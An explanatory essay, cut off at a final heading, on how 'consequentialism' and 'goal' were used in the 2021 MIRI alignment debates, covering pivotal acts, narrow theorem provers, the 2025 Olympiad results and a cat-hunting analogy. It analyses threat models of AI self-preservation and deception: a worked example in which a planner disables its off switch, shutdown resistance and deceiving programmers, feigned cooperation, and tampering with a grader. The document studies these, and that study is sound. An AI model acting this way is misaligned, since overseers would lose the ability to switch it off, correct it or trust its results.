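# What "goal" meant in the 2021 MIRI conversations: consequentialist cognition and how others read it

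## The 2021 conversations and the word "consequentialism"

The Late 2021 MIRI Conversations are a series of written debates about how hard it will be to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) safely. AGI means AI that can learn and act across roughly the range of subjects that people can. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group, hosted the debates. Its researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares thought that alignment, or getting such a system to do what its makers intend, was extremely difficult and that nobody was on course to solve it in time. Most of the people they debated were more hopeful.

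Much of the argument depended on the word "consequentialism", which Yudkowsky used for choosing actions or plans by the outcomes they lead to. He held that an AI able to solve very hard practical problems would by default choose this way, and that this was dangerous whatever else was true of the AI. Others often took him to be predicting what an AI would want. The word "goal" covers both ideas, and the speakers seldom said which one they meant.

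### Participants and format

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher from outside MIRI, and Yudkowsky held the first debate, *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty*, on 5 and 8 September 2021. They typed to each other on Discord in sessions of about four hours with breaks, while Soares moderated and others looked on. After each session Ngo summarised both sides in a shared document, and Yudkowsky corrected the wording in comments. On 12 September Soares added his own notes because he was not convinced that Yudkowsky's points about consequentialism had got across. Ngo and Yudkowsky resumed on 14 September.

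According to MIRI's index of the series, the talks then turned for some weeks to the speed of AI progress, with Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Carl Shulman among the participants. They returned to alignment between 6 and 14 November, when Yudkowsky talked with Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a research digest. That exchange became the final log, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (Shah and Yudkowsky, 2022).

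Rob Bensinger of MIRI edited the logs and posted them on the forum LessWrong from November 2021 to 28 February 2022, as the sequence *2021 MIRI Conversations*. An open question-and-answer thread, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, followed. Bensinger edited lightly, fixing typos and a few confusing sentences and moving some messages for clarity, so the logs keep false starts, retracted remarks and unanswered questions. Readers have to distinguish Yudkowsky's own messages from passages headed "Eliezer, summarized by Richard", which Ngo wrote. Yudkowsky objected to many of the phrasings in those summaries.

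The speakers had three AI systems in mind. OpenAI's GPT-3 is a language model that continues a given text. DeepMind's MuZero plays games by looking ahead through possible moves, and DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shapes proteins fold into. Yudkowsky attributed GPT-3's abilities to a mass of memorised shallow patterns and doubted that AGI would look much like it, partly because users could not make GPT-3 search deeper, as they could with MuZero.

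### Pivotal acts

Ngo first asked what kind of AI Yudkowsky had in mind when he called alignment difficult. Yudkowsky answered that, at best, there will be a period of three months to two years in which only a few groups have AGI and can choose not to scale it up to the point where it destroys the world. After that too many others will have it, so somebody has to use an early AGI to stop everyone else. An act powerful enough to do this is called a pivotal act. If people could do it unaided, they could start now, so the AI must be able to do something that people cannot.

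His usual example was building self-replicating nanomachines that melt every GPU, the type of chip that AI developers depend on. He used it to illustrate how much power was required, not as a proposal, and said that the act he actually had in mind, which he did not name, would be easier to align. Later in the debate he described the required level as being noticeably better than a human at nanoengineering.

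Ngo suggested weaker candidates. An AI might make progress on alignment faster than people can. It might help monitor all AGI projects so closely that the United States and China could run a joint one without either fearing that the other was secretly racing. Or it might produce evidence of danger strong enough to frighten world leaders into slowing down. Yudkowsky replied that alignment research would involve the AI in even more dangerous work than nanotechnology, since it would have to write AI code and model human psychology in detail. He thought monitoring was either politically impossible or, in any form that governments would accept, too weak. He equated persuasion on that scale with superhuman manipulation, which he considered about the worst thing to try to align.

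Ngo also objected to the frame itself, which he said "builds in doom by default". He expected that AI a little above human level would first bring great wealth and useful science, in a world that took AGI much more seriously. But he agreed to argue within the frame, so the rest of the debate was about AI at the level of capability it assumed. A reader who rejects the frame can accept everything Yudkowsky said about AI at that level and still think that weaker systems will do enough.

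The claim was also about what AI systems would do by default. On the first day, Soares said a possible crux was whether a system capable of a pivotal act would, without serious alignment work, use its outputs "to optimize the future". Ngo agreed that this was a crux for one pivotal act, doing alignment research, and perhaps for a few others, but not for most. When Ngo later wrote that an AI able to do such tasks "will need" a general and flexible search, Yudkowsky objected to the word "need". He said that very little is necessary across all possible designs. He was arguing that the first AGI people manage to build will probably work in one of the easier ways.

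### Where the term comes from

Yudkowsky had used "consequentialist" in this sense since at least 2007. In *Protein Reinforcement and DNA Consequentialism* (2007), a blog post about how genes and brains learn, he considered a squirrel that eats a nut. Eating the nut may lead to offspring months later, because the squirrel digests it, stores fat, survives the winter and mates. No squirrel can follow that chain of events. Natural selection still produces squirrels that eat nuts, because the ones that did so left more descendants, but it takes millions of years and many deaths. Reinforcement learning, in which an animal repeats whatever brought a reward last time, is much quicker. A squirrel can learn within its lifetime which tastes go with calories, but only after it gets the reward.

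A brain that can predict the result does not have to wait for it. Yudkowsky called this ability consequentialist reasoning, or "backward chaining from goal to action". He illustrated it with a 1970 experiment on chimpanzees. The experimenter locks food in a transparent box, puts the key in a second locked box, and so on through five boxes. A second series of five boxes leads to nothing. The chimpanzee chooses between two keys, each of which opens the starting box of one series. Chimpanzees can learn to choose the right key, which requires tracing the series back from the food.

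In the next day's post, *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky wrote that natural selection only "sort-of reasons consequentially", since it depends on results that have already happened. When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned for what already felt rewarding, such as food and sex, rather than for the greatest number of descendants, and in time their descendants invented contraception. So in Yudkowsky's early usage, a consequentialist is a creature that can plan, whatever it plans for.

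The fullest definition is in Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an undated page on a website where Yudkowsky and others explained ideas about alignment. The page defines consequentialist reasoning as selecting policies by their predicted consequences, that is, doing X because X is forecast to lead to a preferred outcome Y. Its example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that cares only about the number of paperclips. The page lists what we assume when we infer that this AI would try to make itself smarter. The AI must be able to forecast the consequences of improving itself and of not doing so, and it must predict more paperclips if it improves itself. It must also rank outcomes by their number of paperclips and output the action with the better forecast.

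By this standard, many ordinary programs are consequentialists. A chess program that searches far ahead is a consequentialist, but only about the chessboard. People can follow a chain of consequences from one domain into another. In Arbital's example, a chess move leads to a won tournament, then to prize money, a rented car and a carton of milk. On Arbital's account, an AI would become a consequentialist about the real world when it began to cross domains in this way. The page uses "pseudoconsequentialist" for processes such as evolution, or a program that learns to play Pong by repeating whatever won before. Their outputs look chosen for their results, but the processes don't forecast anything. The difference shows when circumstances change, as when people began to use birth control and selection did not adjust at once.

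In these conversations, a consequentialist is anything that bases its actions on their consequences. The ethical theory called consequentialism is a separate idea, which holds that the consequences of an act decide whether it is right. A reader asked about this distinction under the first log on the Effective Altruism Forum, and another replied that Yudkowsky had probably coined the term by analogy. A burglar who plans by working backwards from the safe to the guard's tea break is a consequentialist in the cognitive sense, regardless of whether the burglary is morally right.

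### Searching for a high score

Yudkowsky at first avoided the word "consequentialism" in the debate because he thought it had confused people. He spoke instead of problems that involve searching for a state that scores highly when fed into "a result function and then a result-scoring function". On 8 September he explained that he had hoped this would sound abstract enough for people to generalise it. He compared the difficulty to teaching children that 1 + 2 = 2 + 1. Some see at once that the order never matters, while others need to see it with apples and then again with money. He said people kept inventing slightly new forms of consequentialism and thinking they had escaped it. In Ngo and Yudkowsky's second log, he tried "navigating a path through time" on 14 September, though he thought something was lost by giving up the more technical concept.

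The problem he describes is to choose an action *a* that maximises S(R(*a*)), where R(*a*) is the outcome *a* leads to and S is a function that gives each outcome a number. Suppose a program runs a paperclip machine for one day and has three options.

| Action *a* | Outcome R(*a*) | S = paperclips made |
|---|---|---|
| Run the machine as it is | 100 clips, 50 units of electricity | 100 |
| Repair it all morning, run it all afternoon | 140 clips, 70 units | 140 |
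| Run it too fast, so that it breaks before noon | 60 clips, 40 units | 60 |

The program repairs the machine only because of what follows from the repairs, which S does not mention. If S rewarded low electricity use instead, the same program with the same knowledge of the machine would pick the third action and break the machine. The program's skill comes from R and the search through the options, while S determines what that skill is used for, so improving one does not correct the other.

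The formula is an idealisation, since Yudkowsky asked only for a high score and a real search looks at a tiny part of the possible actions. When outcomes are uncertain, the program has to weight scores by their probability, which leads to expected utility theory. The formula also doesn't specify how *a* is found. A chess program computes R with a model of the game. Evolution has no model, and R depends on which organisms actually live and which die. Yudkowsky said that planning is one way to succeed at search, and that for understanding alignment the strength of the search matters more than the details of the process.

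The same example shows why he expected trouble from a strong search. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a supervisor will switch the machine off at noon. Running it as it is yields 50 or 100 clips, an average of 75. The repair yields nothing or 140, an average of 70, and running it too fast still yields 60. Now add a fourth action, which is to make the repair and also disable the switch, for a certain 135 clips. This action scores highest, although staying on adds nothing to S in itself. It would also score highest if S counted pins made or trees planted, because a machine that is off can do neither. This is instrumental convergence, the claim that most final aims give reason to seek the same means, such as survival and resources. A score for low electricity use is an exception, and would put the fourth action last.

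Arbital attributes resistance to shutdown and deception of programmers to some degree of consequentialism combined with some understanding of the relevant domains. A chess program lacks that understanding. It never disables its off switch, because its model contains no switch and its only options are chess moves. Instrumental convergence is therefore a reason to fear a strong search whose model covers the people and machines around it, but not every program that searches. Ngo doubted that a pivotal act requires a model that broad.

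Yudkowsky's own illustration used a time machine instead of a program. He had tried telling people to imagine the paperclip maximiser as a malfunctioning time machine that emits whatever outputs will in fact result in more paperclips. The machine has no thoughts or wishes. He said that if killing the programmers would lead to more paperclips, that is a fact about the world, and the machine's outputs will reflect it.

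### Senses of "goal"

The time machine has a goal in one sense of the word but not in others. Three senses recur in the logs, along with the separate question of what a goal is about. The speakers did not use the labels in this table, which are here only to keep the senses apart.

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plan sense | A plan has a goal if it reliably brings about one outcome despite varied circumstances | A business plan that makes its owner rich whatever the competition does |
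| Search sense | A system has a goal if a process in it considers options and keeps those that score well on some outcome | A chess program that looks ahead for winning moves |
| Motive sense | A system's goal is what it uses its planning ability to bring about in the situation it is actually in | A person who plans a career and uses contraception, and so is not planning for descendants |
| Content of a goal | What the goal is about | The number of paperclips in the world, or the system's own obedience |

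The word "consequentialism" was used in all three senses. Arbital's definition describes a process that forecasts and selects, which is the search sense. Soares, who supplied the business plan in his notes of 12 September, headed his first point "The consequentialism is in the plan, not the cognition". Two days earlier, Ngo had written that a real consequentialist has problem-solving skills and also uses them to choose actions that achieve its goals, which is the motive sense. Each meaning is reasonable, but an argument that establishes one does not establish the next without a further step. Plans that work in all circumstances are rare among possible plans, so somebody who finds one can infer that something selected it for working. That selection may have happened long ago, as with instincts, or outside the system that carries out the plan. And a system that searches well when given a problem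 does not necessarily use that ability for its own ends.

Ngo's early questions were mostly about motive. He thought that AI might come to understand the world much better than people do while being much less "agentic", by which he roughly meant having large-scale motivations and the ability to pursue them over long periods. Yudkowsky replied that he would be astonished if such problems turned out not to be search problems. His reply was about search rather than motive, so the two statements do not contradict each other as they stand.

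### The point where others got stuck

Consequentialism was less central to Yudkowsky's thinking than the space it takes up in the logs suggests, and he said so several times. In his summary of the second session, Ngo called it "the core concept" that people have trouble grasping. Yudkowsky changed this to "a concept", and added that he had not talked about it much until people started arguing. During the session he had said that he would have ended up explaining different things if effective altruism, the charitable movement to which many of his listeners belonged, had been run by Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher and a sceptic about AI risk. He wrote that he was puzzled by how often Ngo took something he had happened to say a sentence about to be "the Key Thing". Ngo answered that he had stressed consequentialism because it kept coming up in their first debate, and asked what role it did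 play. Soares described it in his notes as closer to an obvious background fact, which they had discussed at length because many people in the effective altruism community disagreed with it.

On 14 September Yudkowsky made the same objection about recursive self-improvement, the idea of an AI that makes itself smarter and so becomes better at making itself smarter. He said Ngo was turning the point where somebody else had got stuck into "the one big ultra-central thing". On 6 November he wrote a request that now stands at the head of the first log. He asked readers not to describe anything as his main idea or primary argument, and to write "Eliezer replied that" instead of "Eliezer's main reply is". He explained that readers can observe what he replied, but they are guessing at his state of mind when they call a reply his main one. He said that stumbles in earlier summaries had prompted the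 request. One of them may have been in a draft summary that Shah emailed him that same morning, which contained the words "His main argument is roughly as follows". The email is recorded in Shah and Yudkowsky's log.

The request is fair, but Yudkowsky's argument still needs the concept. In its index, MIRI summarises the first debate by saying that every pivotal act Yudkowsky thinks could work requires a powerful process that searches paths through time and picks high-scoring ones, and that such a process is very dangerous by default. Consequentialism is a premise of that argument, and the conclusion fails without it. Ngo's doubts were about this premise. He said on 8 September that Yudkowsky's claims "defer too much to one very high-level abstraction", and Yudkowsky answered that this might be how it feels from the inside not to get an abstraction. By 14 September, Yudkowsky was worried that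 the discussion had become too general, and he asked Ngo for specific ideas that he could try to refute.

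## A theorem prover with no goals in the outside world

On 5 September, the first day of the debate, Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky's view of intelligence ruled out an AI that makes dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. He had in mind an AI trained only to prove theorems, perhaps with one program setting problems for another. In Ngo and Yudkowsky's first log, his intuition was that such an AI could go far beyond human level "without having goals about real-world outcomes".

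A prover of this kind has a goal in the search sense. In the notation used for the paperclip machine, the action *a* is a candidate proof, R(*a*) is a proof checker's output, and S is 1 if the proof passes and 0 if it fails. Nothing in R or S refers to people, electricity or an off switch, so this search, like the chess program's, contains no reason to seek survival or resources. Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether training a very strong prover would produce only this search.

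### Subgoals in mathematics

Ngo thought mathematics was closer to pattern recognition than something like running a company is, because running a company takes long-term memory, motivation and coherence over long periods. He suggested that emotions and reward signals left by evolution drive people to pursue goals, and that an AI without those emotions and signals would be much safer and not much worse at recognising patterns. Yudkowsky replied that human mathematics "is very much about goals", because people prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones.

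Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is an example. Take any finite list of primes, multiply them together and add one. Dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of one, so any prime factor of the result must be missing from the list. To finish the proof, it is enough to show that every whole number above one has a prime factor. A mathematician proves this smaller fact because it completes the larger proof, much as the chimpanzee chose a key because of the box it would open.

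Proving theorems involves planning, but the planning may stay inside mathematics. Yudkowsky accepted this. He sketched a prover with an opaque, learned part that would work like GPT-3 and an outer program, like DeepMind's game-player AlphaZero, that would direct the search. The outer program might be powerful without being able to reason about itself. He said it would plausibly be much easier to build a superhuman prover of formal theorems that was not agentic, and that his model didn't rule it out, though he might turn out to be wrong. He and Ngo were close to agreement on whether Ngo's example was possible.

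### Red cars and blue cars

They disagreed more about how much else a strong prover would be able to do. Yudkowsky said Ngo's estimates had a predictable bias, because people who don't know what it takes to prove theorems imagine the abilities involved as more separate than they are. Humans prove theorems with ways of thinking they also use to chip stone handaxes and deal with other people. If Ngo knew what those ways of thinking were, Yudkowsky said, he would find it more plausible that skill at proofs would carry over to toolmaking and manipulation.

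Yudkowsky's analogy was a system that drives red cars. Nobody can train a system to drive red cars very well without also giving it the basic ability to drive blue ones, because the two tasks have too much in common. Its makers might get it to refuse to drive blue cars, but the ability would be there "whether you like it or not". Yudkowsky added later that such a system need never have driven a blue car, but that very little inside it would have to change for it to start. The analogy is about ability and leaves open what the system would use that ability for.

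On 8 September he explained why he expected training to find general abilities first. Some problems are hard because they contain many subproblems. One could find a separate trick for each subproblem, but it is easier to find overlapping patterns that work together across all of them. He thought that many kinds of search would come across such patterns before finding all the separate tricks. These are the "deep" problem-solving patterns of the debate. A shallow pattern is a memorised regularity that works only on familiar cases.

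As evidence, Yudkowsky cited an earlier debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who had expected AI to need separate training for many special domains. Yudkowsky had answered that people have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", and still design cars. GPT-3 then turned out to be simpler in design and more general than even Yudkowsky had argued it should be. Ngo accepted that this favoured Yudkowsky over Hanson, but said that people will tend to lump human abilities together as one thing as long as nobody knows the mechanisms behind them, which creates a bias in the other direction. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that somebody who had never heard of eyes and ears would be too ready to assume that any mind must both see and hear.

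The analogy illustrates the claim but does not support it. Everyone knows that paint makes no difference to driving, but Ngo wanted to find out how much theorem-proving has in common with manipulating people. When he asked, Yudkowsky said he had not had much luck explaining it to anyone.

### GPT-3 and the genetic bottleneck

Ngo's counterexample was GPT-3, which had learned mostly by predicting text rather than from rewards, and could do a number of reasoning tasks without being very agentic. He said he would have been "significantly less optimistic" if developers had needed to train language models on tasks in complex reinforcement-learning environments before getting them to reason.

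Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3, with its memorised shallow patterns, was very unlike anything natural selection built. He suspected that "Stack More Layers", his name for making the same kind of network bigger, would not by itself lead to true AGI. He thought GPT-3 lacked agency because its training had not found deep enough patterns. Ngo instead concluded that if evolution and AI training work so differently, AI might well be more intelligent than people and less agentic.

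Ngo gave two reasons. The first was the genetic bottleneck: a human genome cannot carry what the parents have learned, so each child has to learn about the world again almost from nothing. Ngo thought this had favoured general learners, and that with a looser bottleneck individual humans would have been much less capable of new tasks. A neural network has no such bottleneck, because it keeps what it learns in its weights throughout training. The second reason was that humans evolved in environments where they had to "run around surviving all day" instead of solving mathematics problems. Yudkowsky agreed with both, and later that day he said that a prover would be slower to generalise towards taking over the world if its design imposed no such bottleneck.

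The bottleneck came up again on 8 September, in a discussion of an AI that designs nanomachines. Ngo suggested comparing how much extra reward the AI would get from modelling humans with how much it would get from becoming better at engineering. If modelling humans added little reward, training would not produce much of it. Yudkowsky answered that humans had not reached nuclear power by being rewarded for nuclear power plants. Selection for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals had favoured the same genes. Ngo said this held only where each generation has to learn new goals. Yudkowsky did not follow, Soares explained that Ngo meant the genetic bottleneck, and they moved on. This was one of Ngo's better objections, because it gives a reason why human evolution might have favoured generality and training a network might not. Yudkowsky did not answer it directly in that exchange.

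### Proofs that would save the world

Yudkowsky said he would be extremely interested in any pivotal act that needed only proofs. He imagined aliens who promise humanity an aligned superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a well-known problem about the prime factors of whole numbers. He said there would then be a plausible way to save the world. Developers could try to build a shallow mind that learned a vast number of proof patterns by playing against itself and relied on huge memory and deep search, though it would never understand mathematics as deeply as people do. He was not sure this would work, but his model did not rule it out.

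Ngo said he was actually thinking of a mind that understood mathematics more deeply than people do and perhaps nothing else. Yudkowsky thought an AI at the level of a "village idiot" that had trained only on subjects like mathematics would probably not destroy the world, if Ngo was right about what was going on inside it. He was more worried about one at Einstein's level. Ngo replied that evolution had done very little to adapt human brains for science, so an Einstein-level scientist should be much easier to build than an AI equally good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky broadly accepted this but said Ngo would overestimate the gap until he knew what the two had in common.

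In the real world, no aliens are offering to trade. Yudkowsky said that solving alignment had almost nothing in common with handing over a proof, and that he knew of no pivotal act that consisted only of mathematics, so the safety of a narrow prover did not reassure him. This argument is separate from the one about deep patterns and depends on the pivotal-act frame.

### Three reasons why science is riskier

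Ngo had chosen theorem-proving as the clearest case and hoped to extend it to scientific problems, of which he saw alignment as a particularly hard one. Yudkowsky gave three reasons why science is more dangerous than proof:

- People have to understand and judge the results, whereas a machine can check a proof. Ngo guessed this reason before Yudkowsky stated it.
- A scientist makes up hypotheses about the real world, so the AI has to model the real world at all.
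- A scientist usually has to design experiments. That means searching for arrangements of things in the world whose consequences will show which hypothesis is right.

Each reason widens the prover's search. If people judge the results, their reactions become part of R. A model of the real world may come to include the AI's operators and hardware. Once the AI designs experiments, its options include actions outside the computer. Under these conditions, a strong search would find reasons to avoid being switched off.

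Ngo replied that most of this was a matter of degree. Some physics equations are barely distinguishable from mathematics, and a file of results from a particle collider is very different from the sights and sounds that reach a body. He thought that an AI could solve scientific problems while hardly knowing that it was an AI or that anyone was training it. He doubted that training would produce self-modelling by accident, even though every organism models itself. Yudkowsky conceded that an AI that only analysed data from a collider it had neither built nor run might be less dangerous than a scientist who experiments, though he thought it would be more dangerous than a mathematician. He still saw no pivotal act that needed only this kind of analysis.

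Ngo also held that an AI could have a little of the ability to reason about affecting the world, and that how much it had might depend on its training data. Yudkowsky answered that the amount mattered less than the machinery needed to do any such reasoning. He compared this to making mRNA vaccines in the sixteenth century, when making one would have been hardly easier than making millions. Ngo then described an AI trained on experiments lasting a few hours or days. It would reason well over that time, but if it ran for a month it would forget what it was doing, because nobody had trained it to have a long-term memory. Yudkowsky considered such limits a sensible precaution but doubted that they would hold. He recalled that Transformer-XL, a language model trained on stretches of about 380 tokens, or pieces of words, then worked on stretches of about 4,000.

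When Ngo spoke of an AI with a "shallow" understanding of cause and effect, Yudkowsky also proposed testing such a system by giving it an example slightly outside its training data and watching it fail. He would have liked to illustrate this with a future model that could multiply 27 by 18 but couldn't work out the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18 metres. He admitted, though, that Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, had already shown that the two tasks were very close together.

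### Ngo's write-up of 25 September

Ngo had spent most of the debate questioning Yudkowsky, so on 25 September he circulated a statement of his own views. He observed that AI had met grand challenges such as chess, Go and protein folding with much less general systems than people had expected to need. He thought this would continue until AI was superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of scientific research, and he believed that Yudkowsky disagreed. Yudkowsky commented that he was "pretty fine with something proving the Riemann Hypothesis before the world ends". He doubted that an AI would safely design nanomachines before then. He considered that a different order of problem and, unlike a proof, a possible route to a pivotal act.

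Ngo then disputed the contrast between shallow and deep. He saw a continuous range from memorising patterns to general intelligence. He argued that a system that memorises more and more patterns has to start understanding them abstractly and inferring some parts from others. If the patterns come from the real world, it gradually builds a model of that world. He admitted that he had been closer to Yudkowsky's position before the GPT models appeared, so his view deserved less credit for fitting them. Yudkowsky agreed with the point about memorising, but said one can believe it and still doubt that networks built exactly like GPT will keep getting deeper until they match people.

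Humans looked like the best evidence for a sharp change, because humans have science and spacecraft and chimpanzees have neither. Ngo argued that the underlying algorithms had probably changed little, because the two species have similar brains and diverged recently. He attributed the difference to bigger brains, small adaptations for learning from others, such as infants' attention to language, and a rich culture to grow up in. AI systems learn from human culture from the start, so they would not get the same sudden gain from it later.

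He predicted from this that if an AI trained only to answer questions reached human level, getting it to match people at a range of real-world tasks without further training would be more like teaching science to chimpanzees than teaching an adult a new abstract subject. Beth Barnes, another participant, doubted this because she thought predicting the world and influencing it might have much more in common than chimpanzee life and science do. Yudkowsky asked what restricted set of questions would be enough to save the world if answered, without needing a dangerously general engine to answer them. He also said that an AI that only writes plans becomes an agent as soon as somebody connects its output to a motor.

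Ngo expected three kinds of training to contribute to AGI: learning to predict text, video and other data; reinforcement learning on bounded tasks, probably with human feedback; and open-ended reinforcement learning, in which agents pursue long-term goals in rich environments. Most of his probability of catastrophe came from the third, which he thought was a long way off, partly because rich artificial environments would be hard to build. Yudkowsky disagreed that they would be hard to build, because setting a hard problem takes less effort than solving it. He agreed that bounded tasks could be safer, but attributed this entirely to the bounds, not to the human feedback. At the end of the document, Ngo wrote that he had found the arguments about consequentialism less convincing than he expected. His overall estimate of AI risk still went up, because he had become less optimistic about what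 governments would do.

### A sharp change or a gradual one

Soares thought this was close to the heart of the disagreement. In his notes of 12 September he wrote that systems that memorise vast numbers of shallow patterns would neither destroy the world nor save it. He expected a "phase shift" when AI began to make plans deep enough to be dangerous, and expected the real difficulties of alignment to come after it. He suspected others found the phase shift unlikely. He admitted that GPT-3 had surprised him and that he might be surprised again.

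Shah drew the same contrast in November. He agreed that high-impact plans require consequentialist reasoning, though he was more hopeful about aiming it at good ends. In his log with Yudkowsky, he wrote that he expected heuristics to become gradually less shallow until they produced such plans, while he took Yudkowsky to expect "a sharper qualitative change". Yudkowsky did not say whether this was right. He asked what a safely narrow AI could do to help with alignment, and predicted that people would think of giving mathematicians hints for their proofs, see that this was too weak to matter, and go back to speaking in generalities.

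Christiano had made a related claim in September, in his logged conversation with Yudkowsky. He said that AI would probably move slowly through the range of human performance on many tasks, whereas he took Yudkowsky's view to imply that AI would pass quickly from much worse than people to much better.

A system's abilities can change abruptly without an abrupt change in how it works. Carl Shulman commented on Ngo's write-up that reducing the error rate at each step of a long chain of reasoning could have disproportionate effects. Suppose an argument takes 100 steps, errors are independent and nobody corrects them. A reasoner that gets 95% of steps right will complete the argument 0.6% of the time. At 99% it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time. The system goes from almost never finishing a long argument to usually finishing it, though each heuristic has improved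 only a little, as Shah expected. Such a jump would not by itself show that a different kind of planning had appeared, so Soares would still have to show that. But Shah could not assume that the change would be slow enough for people to react.

Yudkowsky's position was also hard to test because he withheld the details. He commented on the write-up that he had a detailed picture of what GPT-like systems lacked, but that the world would not benefit if he won the debate by publishing it. His reason is understandable, but Ngo had no list of missing abilities to check against later systems.

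### The Olympiad gold medal of 2025

In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records his probability as 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%. In July 2025, experimental language models from Google and OpenAI solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and Christiano confirmed that the prediction had come true. He had said beforehand that an AI gold by 2025 would raise his probability of a very abrupt AI takeoff from 30% to 50%. He had also warned that the bet would show little about the nature of intelligence, because he and Yudkowsky were hopeful about similar methods for proving theorems.

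OpenAI's model was not a specialised prover. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes Alexander Wei, a researcher at the company, who said that OpenAI had not used a narrow method made for the task and that the model wrote its proofs in ordinary language without tools or internet access. Developers usually train such models first to predict text and then by reinforcement learning, much of it on problems whose answers a program can check. The models learn to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

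The medal is consistent with Ngo's expectation, which Yudkowsky had not disputed, that AI would become superhuman at proving theorems, but a contest for school students is too low a bar to confirm it. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof was close to the specialised prover Yudkowsky described. It combined a language model with AlphaZero's method of learning and helped to reach silver-medal standard at the Olympiad in 2024, but general models overtook it. This fits Yudkowsky's expectation that the first very capable systems would not be narrow. It is weaker evidence for the claim about red and blue cars, because developers trained these models on text, code and mathematics together. The results therefore cannot show whether training on one of these would have been enough for the others.

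The evidence on Ngo's condition about reinforcement learning is mixed. GPT-3 could do some reasoning without any such training, so the condition that would have made him significantly less optimistic was not met in the form he described. But the best reasoning models later needed a great deal of reinforcement learning. He could fairly find some reassurance in the fact that mathematics problems with checkable answers are more like his bounded tasks than the open-ended training he feared. GPT-3 offers less reassurance, because it reasoned much worse than later models that had this kind of training.

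Yudkowsky's doubt about stacking more layers was also half right. Developers added to text prediction a way for models to reason longer on harder problems, which is roughly the adjustable depth of search he had found missing in GPT-3. But they built on GPT-style language models, and he had expected AGI to come from systems that looked different. He had also proposed a test to Ngo, that a shallow system fails slightly outside its training data. The Olympiad models did fairly well on this test, solving five of the six problems in a contest that sets new ones every year, although a new problem can still resemble old ones.

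The record doesn't clearly support either side on whether the change was sharp. In the announcement reproduced in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025), Wei listed four mathematics tests that AI had passed in turn, with problems that take the best human solvers about 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 minutes each, which looks like steady progress. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) likewise argued that the medal did not mark a jump, because the five Olympiad problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve. Yet AI had gone from silver-medal standard to gold in a year, and Christiano had given gold only an 8% chance, so progress through this part of the human range was faster than he expected. We cannot tell from the scores whether the systems began to plan differently as they improved, since the arithmetic of long arguments could produce the same rapid rise without such a change.

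These proofs don't show what motivated the system. To find a proof several pages long, a system has to choose many steps for what they lead to, so it is hard to deny that it has a goal in the search sense. But a grader, human or machine, judges a proof without regard to why it was written. A system that cares only about the problem in front of it would submit the same proof as one that wants a high grade from its trainers, or one that has plans of its own and finds it useful to cooperate for now. Telling them apart requires situations in which they would act differently, such as one where the system could get a better grade by tampering with the checker than by finding a proof.

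## Where the goal is in a cat catching a mouse

On 8 September, Ngo asked Yudkowsky to describe the closest thing to real consequentialism in people. Yudkowsky answered that people contain fragments of it, and that what they do works only to the extent that those fragments add up to a rough copy of the real thing. He said one can notice it when a person put in different environments gets food in each, because something inside the person must in effect be searching for movements that end in food. He and Ngo spent about the next half hour discussing where in an animal that something might be.

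### Between the eyes and the paws

Ngo began with the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes vision. He thought it recognised patterns and did not search for high-scoring results. Yudkowsky agreed, and remarked that no animal consists of a visual cortex alone. The rest of a cat has to find movements that end with a caught mouse. Ngo therefore proposed that the consequentialism happens after the cat recognises the mouse and before its motor cortex signals the pounce.

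The proposal fitted his hope for AI that understands the world well without being very agentic. If an animal recognises things with one part of its brain and pursues them with another, developers might be able to build an AI that recognises things without pursuing them.

Yudkowsky replied that everything between seeing and pouncing is the whole cat, which he called "a baby consequentialist" because it gets similar results even as its surroundings vary. He accepted that the visual cortex contributes less to this than other parts do, but thought it risky to look for consequentialism part by part, since somebody could inspect every neuron that way and never find any.

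Yudkowsky's own account relied on the cat's past. As far as he knew, cats don't imagine plans that span many domains. When a cat misses a mouse, the failure slightly alters many parts of its brain. When the cat hunts its next mouse, it uses the altered parts much as one looks up an answer, and it may not be doing any obvious search at that moment. The parts all push towards catching the mouse because past catches and misses shaped them. By the same reasoning, he said, the visual cortex is not part of this learning loop if missing a mouse leaves it unchanged.

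Ngo and Yudkowsky described the cat in different ways that can both be true. Ngo was looking for a goal in the search sense, and he expected the search to happen during the hunt. Yudkowsky was describing a goal in the plan sense, since the cat's hunting brings about the same outcome in varied circumstances. His account also included a search, but most of it had happened earlier, in the cat's previous hunts and in the lives of its ancestors.

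### Evolution, conditioning and planning

Ngo took this to mean that animals have "three levels of consequentialism": evolution, reinforcement learning and planning. Yudkowsky did not accept the word "levels" for the last two. He described them as two of the rules inside animals that evolution kept because they helped ancestors reproduce. One is conditioning, which is reinforcement learning in an animal, and the other is searching through imagined plans. When Ngo's written summary called evolution "one source" of consequentialism in living things, Yudkowsky changed this to "the ultimate source".

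Evolution explains a cat's interest in small moving animals, and conditioning improves the timing of its pounce. A person after the same mouse can also imagine putting a box by the hole in the wall, realise that the mouse would run behind the cupboard, and choose a better place for the box before trying anything. The person still relies on practised habits to handle the box, and both the habits and the planning come from brains that evolution built. The word "levels" can therefore mislead by suggesting that planning sits on top and directs the rest.

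Yudkowsky still thought planning made a large difference. He said explicit search is part of why people have spaceships and cats do not.

### A poem written a few words at a time

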